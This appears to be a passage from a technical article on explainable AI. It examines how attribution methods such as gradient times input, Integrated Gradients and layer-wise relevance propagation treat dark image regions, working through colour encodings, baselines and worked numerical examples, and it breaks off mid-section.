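# Brightness and bias in attribution maps: do explanation methods favour or neglect dark image regions?

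## Attribution maps, pixel values and the question about dark regions

An attribution map is an array of scores, the same size as an image, in which each score estimates how much one pixel contributed to a neural network's output. Researchers usually display the map by colouring the image according to the scores, and also call it a saliency map, relevance map or heatmap. Attribution maps are part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, and are commonly used to check what a trained network responds to. Several research groups have noticed that maps from some popular methods follow the brightness of the image. Dark regions often come out nearly blank, even where a dark object ought to matter, but under other settings they can score highest. The question is how much of this comes from the network and how much from the method that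 produced the map.

An image classifier receives a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels as 49,152 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The network passes these through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, using weights learned in training, and outputs a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". Most networks in this literature are convolutional, which means that their early layers slide small filters across the picture and record where each filter's pattern occurs.

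An attribution map assigns each input number a contribution to a single class score, usually that of the correct class (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks*). There are thousands of unknowns and only one output, so infinitely many sets of contributions would fit (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*). Every method therefore adds its own rules. A common one is completeness, which requires the contributions to add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and what the network would give for some reference image. These rules can make a map depend on brightness in ways that do not come from the network.

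Every pixel goes into the sums in a classifier's first layer, including the black ones, so a blank region on an accurate map means at most that the output depended little on those pixels. People nevertheless tend to read the map as a record of what the network looked at, partly because a warm patch over a dog's head resembles a trace of someone's gaze. The field's vocabulary encourages this reading. For example, Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains one method as a way to find where a layer "looks". People also have a practical motive for reading maps this way. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a radiologist who would probably trust a network's cancer diagnosis on hearing that it rested on the same tissue she had picked out, and who might dismiss the network if the map pointed to tissue with no connection to cancer.

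### Black is a number by convention

The value of a dark pixel depends on the colour encoding, the rule that turns brightness into numbers, so black need not be zero. Image files commonly store the amount of each colour as a whole number from 0 (none) to 255 (the maximum), and programmers rescale these numbers before training. Three encodings matter here. In the most familiar, black is 0 and white is 1. The second reverses these values, and *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used both. The third centres the values on zero, for instance from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, so that middle grey is zero. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (Brocki and Chung, 2020) describes that range as typical for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

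So a grey pixel at a tenth of full brightness is 0.1, 0.9 or −0.4, depending on a line of code that nobody looking at the picture can see. (Software can also store a colour as hue, lightness and saturation, or HLS, in which case one of the three numbers, the lightness channel, carries most of what the eye takes as light and dark.)

The same picture can be encoded with different pixel values, and a network can be adjusted to give the same outputs for each encoding. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, subtracted 1 from every pixel value and altered the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift, so the original and altered networks gave identical outputs for the same picture. The same method works for a reversed pixel scale if the sign of the first layer's weights is also flipped. A convolutional network that pads the image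 border with zeros needs a new padding value too. Since only the encoding has changed, any resulting change in the attribution map can't reflect a change in how the network treats the picture.

### How the common methods arrive at a score

The plain gradient, the simplest attribution method, measures how much the class score would change for a tiny change in one pixel value. Gradient times input multiplies that gradient by the pixel's value. According to Ancona and colleagues, this multiplication was first proposed to make the maps sharper.

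Integrated Gradients (IG) needs a baseline, a reference image that represents the absence of content and is often all black. It averages each pixel's gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the input image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images at that pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules for passing the output score back through the network, layer by layer. The rules divide each unit's share among the units that fed it, until the whole score is distributed over the pixels.

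Like the gradient calculation, deconvolution sends a signal backwards from the output, but it discards negative signals at each non-linear step. Grad-CAM stops earlier than the other methods, at the last convolutional layer. It weights that layer's feature maps by their gradients, keeps the positive part, and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image, so it marks regions rather than single pixels.

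The key question for dark regions is whether a method's final step multiplies by the pixel's value or by its distance from a baseline. Gradient times input and IG do this explicitly, and some LRP rules do it in effect. The plain gradient, deconvolution and Grad-CAM do not.

Maps also differ in whether they keep the sign of each contribution. A signed map separates pixels that raised the class score, usually shown in red, from pixels that lowered it, shown in blue. A map of absolute values shows only the size of each contribution. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, calls signed maps "attribution maps" and maps without negative values "saliency maps", though many papers use the two terms interchangeably. Taking absolute values makes evidence against a class look the same as evidence for it, and Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradients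 out of their comparison for that reason.

The sign of the gradient also depends on the encoding. If brightening a pixel raises the score for "cat", the gradient there is positive when black is 0. If the encoding is reversed and the network is adjusted to compensate, the gradient becomes negative, because a larger number now means a darker pixel. The pixel would turn from red to blue on the map, although the network still treats it the same way. Absolute values remove this flip, so they are safer for comparing maps across encodings. In colour images, adding signed scores over red, green and blue can make a pixel look unimportant because large positive and negative contributions cancel. Clark and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before they average over the channels.

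### Three explanations of a map that follows brightness

An attribution map may highlight the bright parts of a photograph and leave the dark parts blank because the network really does rely on bright areas. It may have learned to do so in training. If most of the vehicle pictures in a training set are light and most of the animal pictures are dark, a network can gain accuracy by attending to brightness, and a good map should show this. A network could equally rely on darkness, for example by recognising sunglasses by their black lenses.

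Another possibility is that the method weights pixels by their numerical value. Brocki and Chung argue this for methods that end by multiplying by the input. A black pixel encoded as 0 then scores zero however the network uses it, while in an encoding centred on zero, middle grey pixels score zero instead. The method therefore favours values far from zero rather than brightness itself, although in the familiar encoding those values belong to the bright pixels.

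It is also possible that edges and contrast drive the map. Bright objects often stand out sharply from their surroundings, so a method that only traced outlines would highlight many bright things and neglect many evenly dark ones. Haufe and colleagues cite several studies in which attribution maps resembled the output of simple edge detectors, which mark abrupt changes in the picture and need no trained network. Clark and colleagues group high intensity and high local contrast together as "feature salience", and use the reversed encoding to tell them apart. The edge filter they use for comparison responds to the difference between a pixel and its neighbours, and reversing the encoding changes the sign of that difference but not its size.

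A map that follows edges could still be accurate, because the early layers of convolutional networks respond to edges. More than one explanation can also be true at once. A network can rely on a bright object with a sharp outline, and the method can then exaggerate the object's score because its pixel values are large. The explanations can be tested because they predict different results when an experimenter changes the encoding, the training or the picture. The table gives the predictions for the size of the scores, ignoring their sign.

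| Explanation | (a) Reversed encoding, same picture and same network function | (b) Network retrained so that brightness no longer predicts the class | (c) Darkened test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network relies on dark or bright areas | No change | The link between scores and brightness weakens | Scores change along with the network's output |
| The method weights pixels by their numerical value | Scores tend to shift from bright areas to dark ones, or back | No change | Darkened areas lose score if black is 0 and gain it if black is 1 |
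| Edges and contrast drive the map | No change | No change | Scores fall where darkening flattens the contrast, and otherwise stay much the same |

Test (a) is the cleanest way to catch a method that weights by value, since nothing else in the table predicts a change. Published studies mostly approximate this test. Kindermans and colleagues held the network's function fixed but shifted the values instead of reversing them. Clark and colleagues reversed the values but trained new networks on the reversed images, and these networks may have learned something slightly different. The result for IG also depends on how the baseline is defined. If it is defined as "black" and re-encoded with the picture, the distance between the two stays the same and the map does not change. If it is defined as "all zeros", reversing the encoding unintentionally turns a black baseline into a white one.

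Test (b) checks whether a map reflects what the network learned. Clark and colleagues train networks in three settings. In the confounded setting, an added feature, such as a watermark or a change of lightness, appears mostly in one class. In the balanced setting, the feature is equally common in both classes, and in the unmanipulated setting, it is absent from the training images. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should differ between these settings.

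Test (c) is the easiest to run but the weakest. Images are usually darkened by multiplying all pixel values by a factor below 1. With black at 0, this reduces both the values and the contrast, so lower scores in the darkened area could come from value weighting, from edges, or from a network that relies on brightness. Subtracting a constant preserves the contrast as long as no pixel reaches the bottom of the scale. If the network's output stays the same, the scores of a method that satisfies completeness must also add up to the same total, so darkening the whole image can redistribute the scores but can't shrink them all. Darkening only one region is more informative, provided that this doesn't create a new edge around the region and that the experimenter also records any change in the output.

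### Faithfulness and informativeness

Much of the argument over these maps conflates two standards of correctness, faithfulness and informativeness. A map is faithful if it agrees with what the network uses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a map that neatly outlines a cat may look convincing without showing what the network uses. A feature of the data is informative if it is statistically associated with the correct label, whether or not a given network uses it.

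*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which the best classifier uses a measurement that has no predictive value on its own. One measurement contains the relevant signal mixed with a disturbance, and a second contains only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the disturbance from the mixed measurement and recovers the signal perfectly. Statisticians call the second measurement a suppressor variable, and Haufe and colleagues mention lighting as a feature that could be one in photographs.

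Suppose a network has to decide from photographs whether a wall is white or pale grey. The wall's pixels depend on both the paint and the light in the room. The floor is always the same dark wood, so its pixels depend only on the light. On its own, the floor gives no information about the paint, but a good network will use it to correct for a dim room. A map that highlights the floor is then faithful but fails the test of informativeness. The reverse also happens. If the vehicle pictures in a dataset tend to have bright skies, but the network uses the wheels and ignores the sky, a map that highlights the sky is unfaithful even though the sky is informative.

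Even the word "uses" is ambiguous here. If the lamp dims, the network's answer about the wall ideally stays the same, because floor and wall darken together and the correction works. But editing only the floor pixels may change the answer. Because of cases like this, Haufe and colleagues question whether a model should be said to "use" a feature at all. They and Wilming and colleagues would call a feature important only if it has a statistical association with the label. They argue that people read maps to learn about diseases, faulty data or useful interventions, and that a suppressor misleads them about all of these. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that in practice the methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, which do have an association with the label.

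It is fair to demand informativeness from a tool for scientific discovery, but faithfulness is the relevant standard for dark regions, where judging by informativeness can lead to the wrong conclusion. A method that leaves the dark floor blank merely because its pixel values are close to zero would pass the informativeness test by accident, even though its map would misrepresent the network's behaviour.

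Test (b) calls for the same caution, because retraining changes which features are informative but affects what the network uses only indirectly. In the balanced setting, a watermark has no association with the class, but Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network may still use its pixels to subtract it from the fur underneath. A map that still highlights the watermark in this setting fails on informativeness, but whether it also fails on faithfulness depends on how changing those pixels affects the network's output.

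## How brightness enters the formulas

A picture with only two pixels is enough to show how an attribution formula can favour bright or dark areas. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the pixel values, with black at 0 and white at 1, and let the network compute

$$f = -2x_1 - 2x_2 + 4$$

This network detects darkness. Its output is 4 for two black pixels and 0 for two white ones, and both pixels have the same weight, −2. Suppose the first pixel is nearly black, at 0.05, and the second nearly white, at 0.95. The output is then −0.1 − 1.9 + 4 = 2. Several common methods give the bright pixel a negative score that is much larger in magnitude than the dark pixel's score, although most people would probably credit the dark pixel with the output of 2, since the network responds to darkness and the bright pixel has hardly any. Changing only the colour encoding can reverse this result.

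### Gradient and gradient times input

The plain gradient gives pixel $i$ the score

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

which is −2 for both pixels here. The pixel's own value does not appear in the formula. It can still have an influence in a real network, because most image classifiers contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Brightening part of a picture can switch some of these units on or off, and this changes the gradient. But nothing in the formula forces a black pixel to score low. *SmoothGrad* (2017) calls the resulting picture a sensitivity map and makes it less speckled by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the image, which brings in no pixel value either.

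Gradient times input adds the factor that matters:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The idea comes from linear models. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who debug these models routinely look at each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value, and that the gradient is the natural counterpart of a coefficient in a deep network. In the two-pixel network, the dark pixel scores −0.1 and the bright one −1.9. The bright pixel's score is 19 times as large, although the weights are equal, and a pixel at exactly 0 would score 0.

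Reversing the encoding, so that white is 0 and black is 1, changes each value to $u = 1 - x$ and the network to $f = 2u_1 + 2u_2$. The dark pixel is now 0.95 and the bright one 0.05, and gradient times input gives them scores of 1.9 and 0.1. Centring the original values on middle grey, with $c = x - 0.5$, turns the network into $f = -2c_1 - 2c_2 + 2$. The dark pixel is then −0.45 and the bright one 0.45, and their scores are 0.9 and −0.9. All three versions give the same output for any given picture, and for this one it is 2.

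A little algebra shows what the encoding does in general. Let $s$ be a pixel's brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let $s_0$ be the shade that has the pixel value 0. Any encoding that shifts, stretches or reverses the scale can then be written as $x = a(s - s_0)$, where $a$ is a constant. A small change in $s$ changes $x$ by $a$ times as much, so the gradient with respect to $x$ is $1/a$ times the gradient with respect to $s$. When the two are multiplied, $a$ cancels:

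$$x\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = (s - s_0)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial s}$$

The encoding therefore affects gradient times input only by determining which shade has the value 0. Pixels of that shade get a score of zero, and pixels far from it can get large scores.

### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Integrated Gradients has a similar factor, but measures from a baseline that the user chooses. If $x'$ is the baseline image, pixel $i$ gets

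$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The integral is the pixel's average gradient as the image fades in from the baseline ($t = 0$) to its final state ($t = 1$). Programs approximate it with a sum over intermediate images. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 images are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

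The factor in front of the integral is the distance between the pixel and its baseline value. If that distance is zero, the score is zero, whatever the gradients are. For example, if the dark pixel is made fully black ($x_1 = 0$), the output rises to 2.1. With a black baseline, IG then gives this pixel a score of 0, even though painting it white would cut the output from 2.1 to 0.1.

With the original values of 0.05 and 0.95, the gradient is −2 at every point on the path, so IG reduces to (value − baseline) × (−2). A black baseline gives 0.05 × (−2) = −0.1 and 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9. A white baseline gives (0.05 − 1) × (−2) = 1.9 and (0.95 − 1) × (−2) = 0.1. A middle-grey baseline gives 0.9 and −0.9. Gradient times input produced the same three pairs under the three encodings. For a linear network, changing the encoding under gradient times input is equivalent to changing the baseline under IG,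 though people may not notice that they are making a choice when they use a particular encoding.

The distance factor is also what makes IG satisfy completeness. While the picture fades in, pixel $i$ changes at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's rate times its gradient. Adding this up along the whole path gives the total change in output, and pixel $i$'s part of the total is exactly $\mathrm{IG}_i$. Hence

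$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

In the example, the network outputs 4 for the black baseline, 0 for the white one and 2 for the grey one. The scores therefore add up to −2, 2 and 0 respectively. Without the distance factor, the average gradients would add up to −4 in every case, which is unrelated to the differences in output between the image and the baselines.

DeepLIFT, a faster method related to IG, also multiplies by the distance from a reference image. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which describes DeepLIFT, notes that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of all zeros. For a linear network, the gradient-times-input scores add up to exactly $f(x) - f(0)$. For other networks, their sum is a first-order approximation of that difference, because it assumes that the slope at the picture stays the same all the way down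 to zero.

Occlusion uses no gradients, but it also depends on a baseline. It sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how much the output changes, so a pixel that is already zero scores zero. Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion, too, amounts to multiplying the pixel value by an average gradient. In the two-pixel network, occlusion gives −0.1 and −1.9 when black is 0.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) separates methods with a built-in baseline from those with a chosen reference, and finds that a feature with a large score under one baseline can be irrelevant under another. Two maps that disagree about a dark region may therefore both be correct if they use different baselines.

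### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In the rules of LRP, let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from input $i$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, and $b_j$ the constant that unit $j$ adds to its weighted sum, which engineers call its bias. If $R_j$ is the relevance that has reached unit $j$, the epsilon rule gives input $i$

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj} + b_j + \varepsilon_j}\,R_j$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. At the lowest layer $x_i$ is the pixel value. It multiplies the whole expression, so a pixel at 0 receives nothing from any unit.

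In the two-pixel network, with $\varepsilon$ small enough to ignore, the epsilon rule divides the output of 2 into −0.1 for the dark pixel, −1.9 for the bright pixel and 4 for the bias. The pixel scores match those from gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule is equivalent to multiplying the pixel value by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of each unit's output to its input replaces its slope. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the two methods give the same pixel scores in any network whose only non-linearities are ReLUs.

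Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, also arrive at the zero baseline, by interpreting LRP as a series of small linear approximations that each compare a unit's inputs with a reference point. For the basic rule, without $\varepsilon$, the reference point is the origin, where all inputs are zero. They add that the pixel scores only approximately sum to the output, because the biases absorb some relevance. How much they absorb, and so how much is missing from the map, depends on the encoding. In the two-pixel network, the bias absorbs 4 when black is encoded as 0, nothing when white is encoded as 0, and 2 when middle grey is encoded as 0.

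The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^+ + b_j^+} - \beta\,\frac{(x_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^- + b_j^-}\right) R_j$$

Here the plus sign keeps only positive numbers, the minus sign keeps only negative ones, and $\alpha - \beta = 1$. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) recommend $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ for sharp maps that include evidence against the class. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ keeps only the evidence for the class. Both versions contain the product $x_i w_{ij}$, so they assign no relevance to a pixel with value 0.

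This rule can be even more sensitive to the encoding than the epsilon rule. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and black at 0, both pixels of the darkness detector contribute negative amounts, so the rule assigns the entire output to the bias and the map is blank. Reversing the encoding changes the scores to 1.9 and 0.1.

The plain gradient, deconvolution and Grad-CAM lack the factor, as does Guided Backpropagation, which filters the backward signal much as deconvolution does. Grad-CAM does multiply, but by activations in a late layer, where zero no longer stands for a shade of the picture. (Rectified Gradients, a filtered variant that Brocki and Chung examined with planted black boxes, does multiply by the input at the end.) LRP itself has rules for the lowest layer without a pixel value. The $w^2$ rule, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions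 with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derive for inputs without bounds, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_k w_{kj}^2}\,R_j$$

It gives each of the two pixels a score of 1 under every encoding. The picture still influences such a map through $R_j$, which depends on the units the picture activates, but the last step does not lower a pixel's score for being dark.

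### When the formulas favour dark pixels

Under gradient times input, LRP-epsilon and LRP-alpha-beta, a reversed encoding gives dark pixels the large values, so they can get large scores. A white baseline has the same effect under IG and DeepLIFT. With centred values or a grey baseline, black and white pixels can both get large scores because they are equally far from zero or the baseline, while middle greys have less potential to do so. This centred setup is common in practice. For their comparison of methods, Ancona and colleagues scaled their photographs from −1 to 1 and used zero as the baseline, so a middle-grey pixel could only get a score of zero.

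An LRP rule designed for images, whose pixels have a lowest possible value $l$ and a highest possible value $h$, can also give dark pixels high scores. Montavon and colleagues call it the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule. It is also commonly called the "box rule", because the bounds confine the image to a box in the space of all possible inputs.

Take one first-layer unit $j$ and ask which image within the bounds would stimulate it least. Wherever the unit has a positive weight, that image needs the lowest value $l$, and wherever it has a negative weight, the highest value $h$. If black is $l$ and white is $h$, the least stimulating image is black under the positive weights and white under the negative ones. The rule uses this image to set the direction of comparison. It shares the unit's relevance in proportion to each pixel's distance from the image, multiplied by the pixel's weight. Writing $w^+$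 for a weight if it is positive and $w^-$ for a weight if it is negative (and zero otherwise), pixel $i$'s share of the relevance is proportional to

$$x_i w_{ij} - l\,w_{ij}^+ - h\,w_{ij}^-$$

Since $w_{ij} = w_{ij}^+ + w_{ij}^-$, this equals

$$(x_i - l)\,w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h)\,w_{ij}^-$$

A pixel's final score is its expression for unit $j$, divided by the sum of these expressions over all the pixels that feed unit $j$, multiplied by $R_j$, and summed over the units.

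The first term is the pixel's distance from black times a positive weight, so it favours bright pixels. The second term multiplies two factors that are negative or zero, so it equals the pixel's distance from white times the size of the negative weight and is largest when the pixel is black. Negative first-layer weights therefore pass relevance to dark pixels. Both weights in the darkness detector are negative, so the dark pixel gets (0.05 − 1) × (−2) = 1.9 and the bright pixel gets (0.95 − 1) × (−2) = 0.1.

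The encoding doesn't affect the result either. Reversing it flips the sign of every weight but also swaps the shades that $l$ and $h$ stand for, and the two changes cancel. Shifting it moves $x_i$, $l$ and $h$ by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. The table lists the results, with the dark pixel's score first in each pair.

| Method | Black = 0, white = 1 | White = 0, black = 1 | Black = −0.5, white = 0.5 |
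|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −2, −2 | 2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| Gradient times input; LRP-epsilon | −0.1, −1.9 | 1.9, 0.1 | 0.9, −0.9 |
| LRP-alpha-beta (α = 1, β = 0) | 0, 0 | 1.9, 0.1 | 0.62, 0 |
| LRP $w^2$ rule | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| LRP box rule | 1.9, 0.1 | 1.9, 0.1 | 1.9, 0.1 |
| IG, black baseline | −0.1, −1.9 | −0.1, −1.9 | −0.1, −1.9 |
| IG, white baseline | 1.9, 0.1 | 1.9, 0.1 | 1.9, 0.1 |
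| IG, middle-grey baseline | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.9, −0.9 | 0.9, −0.9 |

Whether the box rule favours dark pixels depends on the network's weights. A unit with only positive weights would favour bright pixels, but the first-layer filters of a trained network usually have weights of both signs. An edge filter with a bright side and a dark side can assign relevance to pixels on both sides of an edge. In the middle of an evenly dark area, the filter's weights cancel and it barely responds, so it has little relevance to distribute. A map made with this rule can therefore leave the inside of a dark object blank for a reason unrelated to a zero baseline.

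Montavon and colleagues tried the box rule on a small network trained to detect one handwritten digit next to a distracting one. They set black to −0.5 and white to 1.5, so zero was a dark grey. The box rule's maps lined up well with the digits, while the $w^2$ rule's maps were similar but not perfectly aligned. Sensitivity analysis, here the squared gradient, put a considerable share of its scores on the empty border of the picture. The paper's guarantees hold for networks with no positive biases and with zero inside the permitted range, and ordinary trained classifiers do not necessarily meet the first condition. With positive biases, the formula still distributes all of a unit's relevance, but the least stimulating image may no longer reduce the unit's output to zero.

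### The constant-shift experiment

The two-pixel arithmetic describes a network without hidden layers. Kindermans and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on a trained network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs each. It classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with white strokes on a black background. In the original version, black was 0 and white was 1. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value, which made black −1 and white 0.

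The compensating change in the first layer is simple to derive. Each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum $w^\top x + b$, and a shift by $m$ changes that sum by $w^\top m$. The researchers subtracted this amount from the unit's bias:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b - w^\top m$$

The unit then computes $w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m$, which equals the old sum. Every first-layer unit therefore has the same output as before, and so do all the layers above. The weights and gradients also stay the same. Both versions classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. The same change to the darkness detector moves its bias from 4 to 0 and its pixels to −0.95 and −0.05. The output stays at 2, but gradient times input goes from (−0.1, −1.9) to (1.9, 0.1), as it did under the reversed encoding, which also gives white the value 0.

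The maps from the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation did not change, nor did those from PatternNet and PatternAttribution, two methods that use the data's statistics to estimate which input patterns a unit responds to. Gradient times input changed because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted input. By the formula, a fully white stroke now gets a score of zero, and the black background can get a nonzero score. LRP also changed, in a version that uses the origin as its reference point. IG gave identical maps when the baseline was an image filled with the dataset's lowest pixel value, because that baseline shifted with the data, but its maps changed when the baseline was all zeros. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

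Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method should satisfy what they call input invariance, meaning that the map should not change when a transformation of the input does not affect the network's behaviour. To show how much a violation can distort a map, they replaced the uniform shift with a checkerboard and then with a hand-drawn cat. They chose the shift for one digit so that gradient times input would produce a cat, and limited it to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. Gradient times input, LRP and IG with both baselines all showed a cat as the explanation for the digit, but PatternAttribution did not.

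This is damaging for gradient times input and LRP, because they give the user no baseline to correct. It is less damaging for IG. The researchers added the cat to the pictures but kept a uniform image as the baseline, so the difference between picture and baseline contained a cat. If they had added the cat to the baseline too, the difference would have been the same as without the cat, and the cat would not have appeared in the map. They note that normalising the data to undo the shift would repair many of the methods, though not for every transformation. They compared maps by eye, using a small network and simple pictures, so the experiment shows that the artefact exists but does not measure how large it is in photographs.

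### The case for black as absence

The developers of these methods included the factor deliberately. Sundararajan and colleagues start from how people assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. An attribution therefore needs a baseline for comparison. For object recognition they propose a black image, because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. If the score at the baseline is zero, completeness means that the contributions add up to the output itself, so the user can ignore the baseline when reading the map.

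They also argue against using the plain gradient. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any larger input. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives the input no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it. IG adds up the gradients along the whole path from the baseline and gives the input its full credit of 1.

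Ancona and colleagues argue for the factor with an investment example. A model predicts final savings as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the saver has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying each gradient by the amount invested gives $105,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second. The ranking reverses because the products measure how much each investment contributes to the total, rather than the effect of a small change. Samek and colleagues argue similarly that a feature of an image should count only if it is present and the classifier responds to it. They found that sensitivity analysis of a scooter photograph marked stretches of empty street. They explain that drawing something like a motorbike there would raise the score, although the street as it stands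 contributes little to it.

This defence rebuts the charge that a zero for a black pixel is simply a mistake. In the two-pixel network, the attributions −0.1 and −1.9 correctly explain why the output is 2 rather than the 4 that an all-black picture would give. The bright pixel lowered the output. The attributions 1.9 and 0.1 are also correct, but they explain why the output is 2 rather than the 0 that an all-white picture would give. Results under different baselines don't contradict each other, and a user who knows the baseline can interpret any of them.

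The weak point is treating zero as absence. Zero dollars means that there is no investment, but a black pixel in a photograph may belong to the background, a shadow or the object itself. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that, because the baseline has to be a valid input, a feature that happens to have the baseline value looks the same as a missing one. Black does mean absence in MNIST, where it is the background, and *Learning Important Features* gives that as its reason for using zeros there. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that black is not the only option, since an image of pure noise contains no objects either. They mention that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, but this is an advantage for presentation and gives little evidence of what the network uses.

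They also advise users to check that the network's score for the baseline is close to zero, and a black baseline can fail this check. The darkness detector gives the black image its maximum score of 4 and the white image 0, so by this test white is the right baseline, and with it the dark pixel gets 1.9. A black image probably passes for most classes in an ordinary photograph collection, but it is less likely to pass for a class whose members are mostly dark.

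Completeness doesn't favour black either, because it holds for IG with any baseline. It doesn't even require a pixel factor. Montavon and colleagues point out that a map adds up correctly if it spreads the output evenly over all pixels, or if it puts the entire output on the first pixel. Their $w^2$ rule also adds up for the networks they analyse. The distance factor secures completeness within IG, where the total is a sum along a path, but completeness alone doesn't justify giving black pixels a score of zero. The defence hardly applies to gradient times input and LRP-epsilon, whose baseline is whatever shade the data preparation maps to 0. Other baselines may be better suited to photographs, but each needs its own argument about what absence looks like.

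The choice of baseline can change how people interpret a map. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG with a black baseline to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The insides of the lesions got negative scores and their edges positive ones, which the researchers took to mean that the network concentrates on the boundary of a lesion. If the lesions were darker than the tissue around them, as haemorrhages are, a network that looks only for dark spots would produce the same pattern. Brightening the inside of such a spot lowers the output, so the gradient there is negative, and multiplying it by a positive distance from black leaves it negative. Brightening the surroundings increases the contrast and raises the output, so the score there is positive. With a white baseline every distance is negative, so if the gradients kept their signs along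 the path, the scores would change sign and the inside of the lesion would count as evidence for disease.

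## Planted dark objects whose importance is known

When an attribution map leaves a dark region of an ordinary photograph blank, researchers can't tell whether the map is wrong, because they don't know how much the network relied on that region. They avoid this problem by planting a feature, for example by adding a dark object to a random half of the images and training a network to tell the two halves apart. Only the object is related to the label, so a network that succeeds must be using it, and an accurate map should highlight it.

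Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) work out what this guarantees in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They give each image a random label and then add the feature to one of the two classes. A network that ignores the feature should be right about half the time, and is very unlikely to do much better on a large test set. They also point out that a network can use the absence of a feature. If a watermark always sits along the top edge in one class, a clean top edge identifies the other class. The region that should score highly therefore includes every place where the feature could have appeared, even in images without it. The guarantee applies to this region as a whole, not to individual pixels within it.

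### The Rectified Gradients rule

Brocki and Chung used planted black squares to test Rectified Gradients, a method that Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* Maps of the plain gradient look speckled, and Kim, Seo and colleagues attributed this to irrelevant features, which activate units throughout the network and so leave traces in the gradient. Their method is designed to block these traces as the gradient is passed back from the output.

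The plain gradient starts at the class score and works down one layer at a time. At each ReLU, the backward signal passes if the unit was on and stops if it was off. Rectified Gradients sets a stricter condition. If $a_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $R_i^{(l+1)}$ is the signal that reaches it from above, the signal below the unit is

$$R_i^{(l)} = \mathbf{1}\big[a_i^{(l)} R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau\big]\, R_i^{(l+1)}$$

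The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The product of activation and signal estimates how much the unit contributes to the class score, and only units whose product exceeds the threshold $\tau$ pass the signal on. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the products in each layer. Kim, Seo and colleagues used the 98th percentile in most of their comparisons, so about 2% of the units in a layer passed the signal on.

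Their own example has four units with activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gradients of 1, 10, −100 and 1,000. The products are 3, 20, −100 and 0. If only one unit passes the threshold, it is the one with a product of 20. The unit with the largest gradient drops out because its activation is 0, and the unit with a product of −100 drops out because it counts against the class.

At the bottom of the network, the method multiplies the remaining signal by the pixel value and sets negative results to zero:

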